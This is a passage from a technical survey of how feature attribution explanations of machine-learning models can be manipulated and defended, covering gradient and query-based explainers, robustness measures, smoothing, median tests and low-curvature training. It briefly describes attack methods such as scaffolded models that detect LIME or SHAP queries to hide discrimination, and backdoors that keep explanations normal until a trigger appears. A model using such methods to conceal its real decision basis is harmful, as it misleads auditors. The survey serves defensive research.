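# Defenses that make feature attribution explanations robust to manipulation

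## How attributions are computed and what can go wrong with them

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to the output. Physicians, lenders, auditors and engineers can use these scores to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. Since 2019, researchers have shown that someone can manipulate the scores by changing the input slightly or by changing the model, producing a false explanation while leaving the prediction the same. Proposed defenses range from averaging explanations over noisy copies of the input to proving a limit on how much an explanation can change. Each is effective against only some manipulations.

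For example, a neural network might take in the pixels of a chest X-ray and output a score for COVID-19 infection. The attribution has one number per pixel, and software usually displays it as a heat map over the X-ray, brightest where the pixels mattered most. A physician might check that the bright area lies on the lungs. *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) shows such an X-ray beside a copy with a perturbation too faint for people to see. The network diagnosed the infection correctly both times, but the heat map changed.

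Loan applications are a second example, with far fewer features. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) uses the German Credit dataset in its experiments. The dataset describes about 1,000 applicants by their account information, credit history, loan purpose, employment and demographics, and labels each one a good or bad credit risk. Here the attribution is a short list of scores, one each for credit history, employment, gender and so on. An auditor looking for discrimination would check the gender score first. If that score is falsely close to zero, a discriminatory model may pass the audit.

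### Explainers that use the network's gradients

In this section, f(x) is the model's output on an input x, such as the network's score for "infected", and xᵢ is the value of feature i. An attribution is a list of scores φᵢ, one per feature, and an explainer is a method that computes such a list. The formulas below follow *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which puts the main explainers into one notation.

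The simplest explainer is the gradient map, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. Some versions take the absolute value. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network. The gradient map fails where the model's output has leveled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the gradient map marks the feature as nearly irrelevant. Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which gives the same score at x = 1.

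Integrated Gradients gets around the flat spot by collecting slopes along a whole path. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for an absent input, often a black image, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. The exact scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the single feature in the example above receives the full 0.993. The scores also depend on the baseline. For the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of 1/2. A baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Neither result is a mistake, so an unexpected attribution is not necessarily false.

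Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the standard older design for images. It traces gradients back only as far as the last convolutional layer, where each channel k forms a coarse map Aₖ of where in the image some visual pattern occurs. The method weights each map by wₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, and adds up the weighted maps. It then applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the resulting map, ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ), to the size of the image. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) describes Grad-CAM as even faster than the gradient map and particularly vulnerable to manipulation.

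Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. It splits each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays constant from layer to layer.

Most of these methods depend directly on the model's gradient, which can change direction sharply between nearby inputs where the model has high curvature.

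### Explainers that query the model

LIME and KernelSHAP work without access to the model's gradients or weights. Both start by making altered copies of the input. For a loan applicant, one copy might keep the credit history but replace the employment record and loan purpose. Both methods then run the model on each copy and fit a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

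LIME looks for the linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies close to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of features in the explanation. The inventors of LIME chose both by rule of thumb. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic member of the SHAP family, fits the same kind of linear model but takes its weights from game theory, so that the full solution equals the Shapley values. These come from a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players: a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join.

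An exact computation needs 2^d evaluations for d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20. KernelSHAP therefore uses a sample of altered copies of the input. A copy that keeps s of the d original features gets the weight (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)), where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4 and a copy that keeps two has 1/8, so the fit gives more weight to copies that keep very few or nearly all of the features. The other features are replaced with reference values, which by default are chosen as if those features were independent of the ones kept.

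LIME and SHAP query a model on copies of an input with some feature values changed. Real features are rarely independent, so changing them separately can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Because these copies look unlike real data, an attacker can build a scaffolded model that detects them and behaves differently on them than on real data. The explanations can then miss how the model treats real applicants.

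### Where manipulation enters and what the attacker wants

*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematization of attacks on explanations, sorts attackers by what they can change. The weakest attacker can change only the input, and only slightly, usually within a fixed limit. Such an attacker may also be restricted to one patch of the image, or may need a single alteration that works on many images.

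An attacker with access to the model can adjust its weights or replace it. Buyers test models before deploying them, so the altered model must be about as accurate as the original. A stricter requirement is that it agree with the original on nearly every input, including the ones the original gets wrong.

The strongest attacker controls the model, the explainer and whatever connects them, and can therefore return predictions from one model and explanations from another that looks fair. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, report that in theory requesting more explanations cannot stop a remote service from hiding the true reasons for its predictions, and that in experiments users needed an impractically large number of queries to detect the deception.

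These boundaries are not entirely settled. Baniecki and Biecek class scaffolded models as a change to the model, whereas Noppel and Wressnegger class them as manipulation of the whole system. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, later added the dataset as a fourth point of entry; poisoned training data can change a model without anyone editing its weights directly. Some attacks also combine two points of entry. For instance, a backdoor attack alters the model so that its explanations look normal until a particular pattern appears in the input.

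Attackers also differ in their aims. The manipulated X-ray is an example of a prediction-preserving attack, which changes the explanation but not the prediction. A lender who wants to conceal discrimination would have the same aim. A dual attack changes both, so that a misleading heat map supports a wrong diagnosis. An explanation-preserving attack, which Jyoti and colleagues call a trust attack, changes the prediction but not the explanation, so an analyst who inspects heat maps for signs of tampering finds nothing odd. Hahnemann and colleagues add the explanation-only attacker, who changes the explanation and doesn't care whether the prediction changes.

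An attacker may want any explanation map that is far from the original, or one particular target map. Hahnemann and colleagues used a plain square as the target in their tests because it is easy to recognize and very different from ordinary heat maps. The target can also depend on the input, for example when the attacker wants to invert each explanation so that the most important regions appear the least important.

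Some evidence suggests that people fall for false explanations. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which 140 crowdworkers gave 3,500 answers on whether a model had judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly. The researchers had manipulated some of the explanations, and these deceived many participants.

### Measuring how far an attribution has moved

Whether a manipulation counts as severe depends considerably on the measure. Suppose an explainer gives a loan applicant's credit history a score of 0.50, account status 0.30, employment 0.15 and loan purpose 0.05. After a manipulation, the scores are 0.30, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.15, in the same order. The table applies the usual measures to this example.

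| Measure | What it compares | Value if nothing changed | Value in the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | The share of the k highest-scored features that both attributions have in common | 1 | 1 for k = 2, but 0 for k = 1 |
| Spearman rank correlation | The Pearson correlation of the features' ranks | 1 | 0.60 |
| Kendall rank correlation | Pairs of features in the same order minus pairs in reversed order, divided by all pairs | 1 | 0.33 |
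| Pearson correlation | The linear relationship between the two lists of scores | 1 | 0.57 |
| Cosine similarity | The angle between the two lists: their dot product divided by the product of their lengths | 1 | 0.86 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | The average squared difference between scores | 0 | 0.025 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | The brightness, contrast and structure of two heat maps, treated as pictures | 1 | For images only |

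A defense tested only with top-2 overlap would look flawless here, although the manipulation replaced the main reason for the decision. Metrics also differ in how they respond to scale. If an explainer doubled every score, the ranks, the Pearson correlation and the cosine similarity would stay the same, but the mean squared error would grow, so errors from maps on different scales are not comparable. Jyoti and colleagues observe that attack studies often use Spearman correlation and top-k overlap, while defense studies mostly use Kendall correlation and top-k overlap. This makes it awkward to compare an attack's result with a defense's.

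Researchers also report the measurements in two ways. As the German research center DFKI notes, some give the average distance to the original or the target explanation, and others count how often an attack got past a chosen threshold. Counting gives a clear success rate, but the rate depends on the threshold.

Low similarity between two explanations does not prove that an attacker caused the difference. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, with no attacker involved. Robustness tests therefore compare explanations from the same explainer. Even then, random noise can lower the similarity. Jyoti and colleagues report that the first published attack study, by Ghorbani and co-authors, found explanations susceptible to random perturbations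 as well as carefully chosen ones.

### Robustness as a bound on change

The usual definition of attribution robustness fixes a radius δ around an input x and a tolerance ε. Writing D for a distance between attributions and ‖x − x′‖ for the size of the change to the input, the attribution is robust at x if

D(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ ε for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ

Many authors, though not all, consider only inputs x′ that receive the same predicted class as x. Noppel and Wressnegger explain why with the example of a dog picture that the model classifies as a cat after a small change. The explanation should then be free to change, because it now explains a different prediction.

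A second definition ties the permitted change to the size of the perturbation. An attribution is Lipschitz stable if there is a constant K such that

D(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs, or for all pairs within a given distance. This is the stricter requirement. If it holds with K = 2, an input change of size 0.1 can move the attribution by at most 0.2, and in general the Lipschitz version implies the first definition with ε = Kδ. The reverse does not follow, because the first definition permits a jump of the full ε between two inputs that are almost identical. Sarpong and Commey state that gradient maps do not satisfy Lipschitz stability in practice.

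The two definitions often go by the same name. Noppel and Wressnegger found that one group uses "attributional robustness" for the Lipschitz version and two others use it for the fixed-tolerance version, so readers can't tell from the name alone what a defense has achieved. It also matters whether a result covers one input or all of them. A radius that works for one X-ray can be too large for another, particularly one close to the boundary between two diagnoses.

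A related quantity is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution that any perturbation within the radius can cause. Testers can estimate it by searching for perturbations that change the attribution a lot, but a search that finds none may have been too weak. An upper limit requires a proof, which a certificate is meant to provide.

An explainer that returned the same map for every input would satisfy both definitions but be useless, so stability has to be weighed against faithfulness. Both definitions also compare φ(x) with φ(x′) for a single, fixed model. Assessing a model manipulation requires comparing the explanations of the original and altered models on the same input x, because an altered model could be perfectly stable around every input and still yield a false explanation each time.

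### Which defenses address which manipulation

Defenses therefore differ in which manipulations they can counter. Baniecki and Biecek matched published defenses with the attacks each might address. Most of the pairs involve scaffolded models or changes to the input. They found no clear remedy for backdoors or poisoned data, and none of the families below can stop an operator from computing the explanation on a substitute model. The table follows Hahnemann and colleagues in separating low-curvature training from adversarial training, because only the latter trains the model on worst-case perturbations.

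| Family of defenses | What the defender does | Manipulation it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Averages the explanation over nearby inputs, or computes it on a smoother version of the model | Input manipulation |
| Low-curvature training | Trains the model so that its gradient changes slowly | Input manipulation |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on worst-case perturbed inputs | Input manipulation |
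| Projection | Removes the part of the explanation that points away from realistic data | Model manipulation |
| Realistic sampling | Makes the queries of LIME and KernelSHAP resemble real data | Scaffolded models |
| Detection | Checks whether the model treats an explainer's queries differently | Scaffolded models |
| Aggregation | Combines the explanations of several explainers | Input manipulation aimed at one explainer |
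| Certified bounds | Proves a limit on how far the explanation can change | Input manipulation up to the certified radius; in some work, small changes to the model's weights |

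## Smoothing the explanation of a fixed model

Many people who need explanations cannot retrain the model. For example, a hospital may have the weights of an X-ray classifier but not its training images. Smoothing suits this situation because the original network still makes every prediction, and the defender evens out sudden changes in its gradient only when computing the heat map.

### Why a small step can flip the gradient

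The ReLU activation, relu(z) = max(0, z), has a slope of 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions, and the output has constant slopes within each one. Sarpong and Commey point out that the gradient map of such a network is piecewise constant. The gradient stays the same within a region and jumps at the border, so a tiny step across a border can change the gradient abruptly while barely changing the output.

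The maximum of two numbers is about the smallest network with this problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂)

At (1.01, 1.00) the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature receives all the attribution. At (1.00, 1.01) the output is the same, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.01 has moved all the attribution to the second feature. Inputs on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂ have these two different gradients however close they are, so no Lipschitz constant K can hold for the gradient across the kink.

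Both gradients are correct. At (1.01, 1.00), a slight change in x₂ does not affect the output as long as x₂ rises by less than 0.01. But the gradient describes a neighborhood that may be much smaller than the one a user has in mind.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proposed computing the explanation on a copy of the network with the same weights but a rounded activation, softplus:

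softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

The slope of softplus is 1 / (1 + e^(−βz)), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1. The parameter β sets how sharp the bend is, and at large values softplus nearly matches ReLU. With β = 1, the two gradients in the example become about (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). With β = 100 they are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), and with β = 1000 they are nearly back to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dombrowski and colleagues call the method β-smoothing and found that β around 1 works well in practice.

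They also proved a limit on how much the explanation can change. All the inputs with the same output form a surface in input space, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. An attacker who wants to keep the output constant has to move along the surface, and the gradient turns only as fast as the surface bends. For two inputs p and p₀ on the surface,

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

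Here h is the gradient divided by its length, and λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface nearby. The geodesic distance d is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the surface. C depends on the network's weights.

The proof starts from the second derivative of softplus, which is at most β/4. ReLU's second derivative has an infinite spike at zero, which leaves the size of the Hessian unbounded, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes. With softplus, the size of the Hessian stays below β times a constant computed from the weights. Dividing this bound by the length of the gradient bounds the curvature, and adding up the curvature along the path gives the result.

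In the max example, the largest curvature is about 0.71β. The two inputs are 0.014 apart, so at β = 1 the normalized gradient can change by at most 0.010, and it does change by that amount. At β = 100, the limit is about 1.0 and the actual change is 0.84.

The theorem requires both inputs to lie in a small ball within which the surface is connected and the gradient has at least some minimum length c. The inputs must also have equal outputs on the softplus copy, whereas an attacker keeps the original network's output constant. C grows as c shrinks, and it contains products of the sizes of all the weight matrices, so it can be very large for a deep network. Even if C is small, the limit can be large, because two nearly identical images can be far apart in geodesic distance on a strongly curved surface. The theorem is useful because it shows that halving β halves the limit.

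β-smoothing explains a slightly different function from the one that makes the predictions. In the example, the softplus copy with β = 1 outputs 1.70 at both points instead of 1.01. It also depends almost equally on both features, which is a fair description of how the maximum behaves over a wide neighborhood but not of how it behaves at (1.01, 1.00). The mismatch is smaller far from a kink. At (5, 0) the copy's gradient is (0.993, 0.007), close to the true (1, 0).

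Dombrowski and colleagues found that DenseNet-121 needed a larger β than their other networks before its softplus map resembled its ReLU map. They also found that gradient maps became more like LRP maps as β fell, so a heavily smoothed gradient behaves somewhat like a different explanation method. Using softplus for the predictions as well would remove the mismatch between the network being explained and the one making the predictions, but changing the activations can lower accuracy.

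### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad reaches a similar result without touching the network. Smilkov and co-authors introduced it in 2017 to make heat maps look cleaner, before anyone had proposed it as a defense. It adds random noise to the input N times and averages the gradients:

φ(x) = (1/N) · Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

For the maximum function at (1.01, 1.00), each noisy copy yields either (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which feature is larger. With σ = 0.1, the first feature is larger about 53% of the time, so the average tends toward (0.53, 0.47). At (1.00, 1.01), it tends toward (0.47, 0.53). But with only 50 copies, chance typically moves each score by about 0.07, more than the difference between the two inputs' expected scores.

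Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two kinds of smoothing coincide for a network with a single layer, g(x) = relu(wᵀx). If the noise along the direction of w has the density p_β(ε) = β / (e^(βε/2) + e^(−βε/2))², then

E[∇g(x − ε)] = ∇g_{β/‖w‖}(x)

where the right-hand side is the gradient of the softplus version with parameter β/‖w‖. This density looks much like a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.7/β, so a small β corresponds to a lot of noise. The theorem does not extend to deeper networks, although the authors found that the two methods give visually similar maps there.

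β-smoothing takes much less computation than SmoothGrad. It needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50. The gap widens when a user smooths an explainer that is already slow. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, note that averaging a path method over S noisy copies multiplies its K steps by S. With 50 copies and 200 steps, one heat map takes 10,000 evaluations of the model.

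Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, extended the theory to networks of any depth. They showed that SmoothGrad, averaged over infinitely many copies, is exactly the gradient of a blurred model: the original function convolved with Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad therefore also explains a different function from the one that predicts. If the model's output never exceeds F in absolute value, the blurred model's gradient is Lipschitz stable with

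K ≤ 2F/σ²

More noise gives a stronger guarantee, but the bound is less helpful for realistic images. A class probability has F = 1, and with σ = 0.2 on pixel values between 0 and 1, K is 50. An attacker who changes every value of a 224 × 224 color image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 12. Under the bound, the attribution could then change by about 600, although the blurred gradient can't be longer than 4. A useful guarantee from random noise requires a different kind of proof.

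Wang and colleagues also proposed Uniform Gradient, which draws the noisy copies from a uniform distribution of radius r around the input. They borrowed the idea from a technique for smoothing 3D meshes that moves each point to the average of its neighbors. Like SmoothGrad, it requires no retraining and computes one gradient per copy.

### How the smoothed maps held up

Dombrowski and colleagues ran their main experiments on a pretrained VGG-16, a convolutional network, with images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. For each of six explainers, including the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and LRP, they attacked 100 randomly selected images, trying to make each image's explanation match that of another image. Without a defense, the manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets, and the predicted class never changed. ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121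 were similarly vulnerable.

Smoothing reversed much of the manipulation. As the researchers lowered β, the explanation of a manipulated image moved away from the target and back toward the original map for every explainer they considered. Raising σ in SmoothGrad, with ten noisy copies, had the same effect. These attacks were not designed to counter smoothing, so the researchers also attacked the smoothed maps directly. The resulting maps resembled their targets less than in the attacks on unsmoothed explainers, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more so. β-smoothing and SmoothGrad worked about equally well.

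The direct attacks may make β-smoothed maps look more robust than they are. Most attacks on these maps ran for 500 optimization steps, compared with 1,500 for most attacks on the unsmoothed maps, so longer attacks might have come closer to the target. The comparison also measured similarity to the target, but an attack can miss its target and still leave a map that looks nothing like the original.

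Wang and colleagues measured similarity to the original map instead. They attacked each explainer directly, using 500 images from CIFAR-10 (a set of 32 × 32 pictures), 500 from a collection of flower photographs and 1,000 from ImageNet. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. The table gives totals over these four sizes for one of their two attacks, which lowers the scores of the highest-scoring pixels. A Spearman total of 3 would mean that the order of the pixels never changed. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so lower is better.

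| Images | Measure | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Spearman correlation | 1.85 | 1.96 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cosine distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | Spearman correlation | 1.73 | 1.90 | 2.08 | 2.15 |
| ImageNet | Cosine distance | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

On ImageNet, both kinds of smoothing clearly helped. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients did best on both measures, and SmoothGrad preserved the order of the pixels less well than the plain gradient. The researchers called the role of image size an open question. They also used twice as much relative noise for SmoothGrad on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so image size may not fully explain the difference.

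Smoothing also made attacks designed for the plain gradient less effective. An attacker might use these against SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients because attacking either method directly takes much more computation. In a test on 200 ImageNet images, such perturbations disturbed Integrated Gradients more than they disturbed SmoothGrad or Uniform Gradient. This may be because Integrated Gradients averages only along the path from a baseline to the input, which doesn't smooth a nearby kink that the path never crosses. In the max example, with a baseline of (0, 0), the whole path to (1.01, 1.00) lies on one side of the kink, so Integrated Gradients gives (1.01, 0) there and (0, 1.01) at the other point.

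### Taking the median of the noisy explanations

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, so a few copies with extreme gradients can distort its map. Gan, Ji and colleagues replaced the average with a statistical test on the median in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022). Their method, Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA), works with any explainer, including LIME.

MeTFA adds noise to the input N times, ten by default, and computes an explanation of each copy, which gives each feature ten scores. To test whether a pixel's median score exceeds a threshold h, it uses the fact that a randomly drawn score has a 50% chance of lying above the median, whatever the distribution. If the median does not exceed h, the chance that nine or more of the ten scores do is at most 11/1024, or about 1%. The chance that eight or more do can reach about 5.5%. At the usual 5% significance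 level, MeTFA therefore marks the pixel as important only if at least nine of its scores are above h. It marks unimportant pixels by the same rule in reverse and leaves the others undecided.

A related calculation gives a confidence interval for the median, and MeTFA averages only the scores inside that interval to produce its smoothed heat map. With ten copies, these are the second-lowest through eighth-lowest scores. If a pixel's scores were 0.41, 0.44, 0.46, 0.47, 0.50, 0.51, 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.99, SmoothGrad would give it 0.54 and MeTFA would give it 0.49. Making the outlier ten times larger would not change MeTFA's result.

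Under random noise, MeTFA roughly halved the variation in explanations from RISE, an explainer that queries the model on randomly masked images. The MeTFA version of the gradient map varied only 2% to 11% less than SmoothGrad. On a standard faithfulness test, which adds or deletes the highest-scored pixels and tracks the model's confidence, MeTFA made the results slightly worse for two of three explainers and better for the third.

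Gan and colleagues then attacked 100 ImageNet images for each of three explainers: LRP; CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM; and MASK, which searches for a small region that supports the prediction. They also tested an adaptive attacker, who had all of the defender's settings and tuned the attack to the defense. The table shows the average difference per pixel between the final map and the attacker's target, so higher values are better for the defender.

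| Explainer | No defense | MeTFA, ordinary attacker | MeTFA, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

For CAM, the adaptive attack undid more than half of MeTFA's improvement. For LRP and MASK, knowing the defense hardly helped the attacker, though MeTFA had improved MASK only a little. The adaptive attack may also have been weaker than possible, because it tried to make both the plain map and the MeTFA map match the target. Matching only the map that the user will see is easier.

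MeTFA's statistical guarantee covers only random noise around the image the explainer receives. If an attacker has already altered that image, MeTFA draws its copies around the altered version and may assign high confidence to a false score. The test also treats each pixel separately, so with an error rate of up to 1% per pixel, chance alone could put more than 500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image in the wrong category. Gan and colleagues chose not to correct for this because doing so would require many more copies.

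### Other kinds of attack and newer networks

All these experiments used additive attacks, which change each pixel value by a small amount. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) tested smoothed explanations more broadly in *On Smoothed Explanations* and found them robust mainly against such attacks. Combining additive changes with non-additive ones could still manipulate the maps. A slight warp of the image, for example, is a non-additive change that can be almost invisible and yet alter many pixel values by a large amount at edges. Noise and softplus protect against changes that are small in Euclidean distance, the measure used in the smoothing bounds, and such a warp is large by that measure.

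The same study found that smoothed maps were of higher quality than plain gradient maps in some settings and of lower quality in others. More recently, Myana and colleagues tested SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 10% noise on six ImageNet models, three of them transformers. They restored each image's pixels in order of their attribution scores and measured how quickly the model's confidence rose. SmoothGrad came last of six methods on all six models. On ResNet-101, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.40 for Integrated Gradients. The other five methods all integrate along a path, and the test did not include the plain gradient, so it does not show whether smoothing caused the low scores.

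Myana and colleagues propose their own alternative, ERIG, which smooths the weights that a path method gives to the features. At each step along the path, it divides the change in the output among the features in proportion to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and τ is a temperature. In the max example with τ = 3, the two attributions become about (0.59, 0.42) and (0.42, 0.59). The jump at the kink remains but is much smaller. Raising τ shrinks the jump further, until every feature receives the same score and the map is perfectly stable but uninformative. Across the models they tested, Myana and colleagues report that ERIG is about 47 times more stable on average than the next-best method, with no evaluations beyond those along the path. Their proof assumes that the gradient itself is Lipschitz, which is not true of a ReLU network at its kinks.

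Replacing the activations helps less on many current networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, point out that vision transformers already use GELU, a smooth activation, so the benefit of smoothing it further is unclear. GELU's second derivative peaks at about 0.80, the same as that of softplus with β ≈ 3.2. A transformer with GELU has no kinks to smooth, and any fragility in its explanations comes from the weights and attention layers, which replacing the activation does not change.

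## Training networks whose gradients change slowly

Developers can train a network to have low curvature. The same network then produces both the predictions and the explanations, which avoids the mismatch that smoothing introduces. This approach makes training slower and sometimes reduces accuracy, and it is useful only to people who control the training.

### How the Hessian limits the change

The Hessian H records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each feature moves. Over a small step Δ, the gradient changes by about HΔ, and the length of HΔ is at most ‖H‖ · ‖Δ‖. Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Any route from an input x to a manipulated input x′ is a chain of small steps. By adding up the changes along it, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) obtained a bound in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*:

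‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ H* · L

H* is the largest value of ‖H‖ and L is the length of the route. On a straight route, L equals ‖x − x′‖, so the gradient map is Lipschitz stable with K = H*.

The Hessian norm of the softplus version of the max example is at most β/2. With β = 100, the gradient can therefore change by at most 0.71 between the two inputs, and it actually changes by 0.65.

Unlike the earlier bound for softplus copies, this one allows the output to change along the path and needs no minimum gradient length. But H* must bound the Hessian norm at every point on the path, and training can measure the Hessian only at the training images. A network with a low average Hessian norm on its training data may still curve sharply near a new X-ray, so low-curvature training does not provide a certificate.

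### Weight decay, softplus and a Hessian penalty

Dombrowski and colleagues also bounded the Hessian itself. For a fully connected softplus network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, their theorem reduces to

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) · (‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖ + ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖²)

Deeper networks have more terms of the same kind. The limit is again proportional to β, and halving every weight divides the two terms by 8 and 16. This suggests lowering the curvature by shrinking the weights, training with a smoother activation, or penalizing the Hessian directly.

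Weight decay shrinks the weights. It is already a standard tool against overfitting, and it adds almost nothing to the cost of training. Each update subtracts a small multiple of the weight along with the usual gradient step:

w ← w − α · (∂L₀/∂w + λw)

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, α is the learning rate (the size of each update) and λ sets the strength of the decay. It helps ReLU networks too: the researchers proved that the number of kinks crossed and the sizes of the weights limit the total change in the gradient along a route of constant output.

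Training a network with softplus, unlike substituting softplus afterward, lets the weights adapt to it. This adaptation could undo the smoothing, because a network with β = 1 can compute exactly the same function as one with β = 10 if its first-layer weights are ten times as large, its last-layer weights are a tenth as large, and its biases are adjusted to match. In the experiments, training did not undo the smoothing.

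The third method adds the squared Hessian norm to the loss:

L = L₀ + ζ · Σ ‖H(x)‖²

Computing the Hessian H exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a color image of 32 × 32 pixels. The researchers instead estimate its norm using a random vector v with independent standard normal entries. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second, through the dot product of v and the gradient, gives Hv. The average of ‖Hv‖² over many draws approaches ‖H‖², and a single draw was off by only about 6%. The method needs a smooth activation function because a ReLU network's Hessian is zero between kinks.

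The researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 many times with different settings. They compared the gradient maps of all 10,000 test images before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Activation | Weight decay λ | Hessian penalty ζ | Accuracy | Pearson correlation of the maps | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 85.8% | 0.32 | n/a |
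| ReLU | 0.0005 | 0 | 88.6% | 0.45 | n/a |
| ReLU | 0.005 | 0 | 86.1% | 0.62 | n/a |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 0 | 88.8% | 0.49 | 92 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.0005 | 0 | 86.8% | 0.63 | 28 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 | 18 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 0.88 | 3 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. Further gains in stability reduced accuracy somewhat, and the Hessian penalty gave the best trade-off between the two. The network with ζ = 10⁻⁶ also had more stable maps from other explainers. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. Smaller gradients alone don't explain these gains, because the Pearson correlation ignores scale.

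However, random noise is a mild test, because a random step in 3,072 dimensions is affected by roughly the average curvature across all directions, while an attacker can choose the direction with the most curvature. If all the curvature lay in a single direction, a step along it would change the gradient about 55 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. The study did not include optimized attacks.

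### Penalizing the sharpest direction

The gradient can change fastest along the direction that belongs to the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. For a small perturbation of size δ, the change is at most about δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue, which never exceeds the Frobenius norm. Wang and colleagues built a training method on this fact, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR). It minimizes

L₀ + c · ξ_max

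where ξ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss and c is a constant.

SSR works with ordinary ReLU networks. Between kinks, each class score is a linear function of the input, but the loss still curves because the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p. The Hessian of the loss is then

H = W · (diag(p) − ppᵀ) · Wᵀ

where the columns of W are the gradients of the class scores. For CIFAR-10 this is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 10 × 10 matrix with one row per class. The shortcut makes the eigenvalue cheap to find, although training still needs the gradient of every class score, which would be a burden with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

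With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the two score gradients. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an undecided network and 0.0099 for one that is 99% confident, so the penalty nearly vanishes on confident predictions. The penalty mainly pushes the class scores toward similar gradients, which tends to make any jump at a kink smaller, but it does not measure the kinks themselves.

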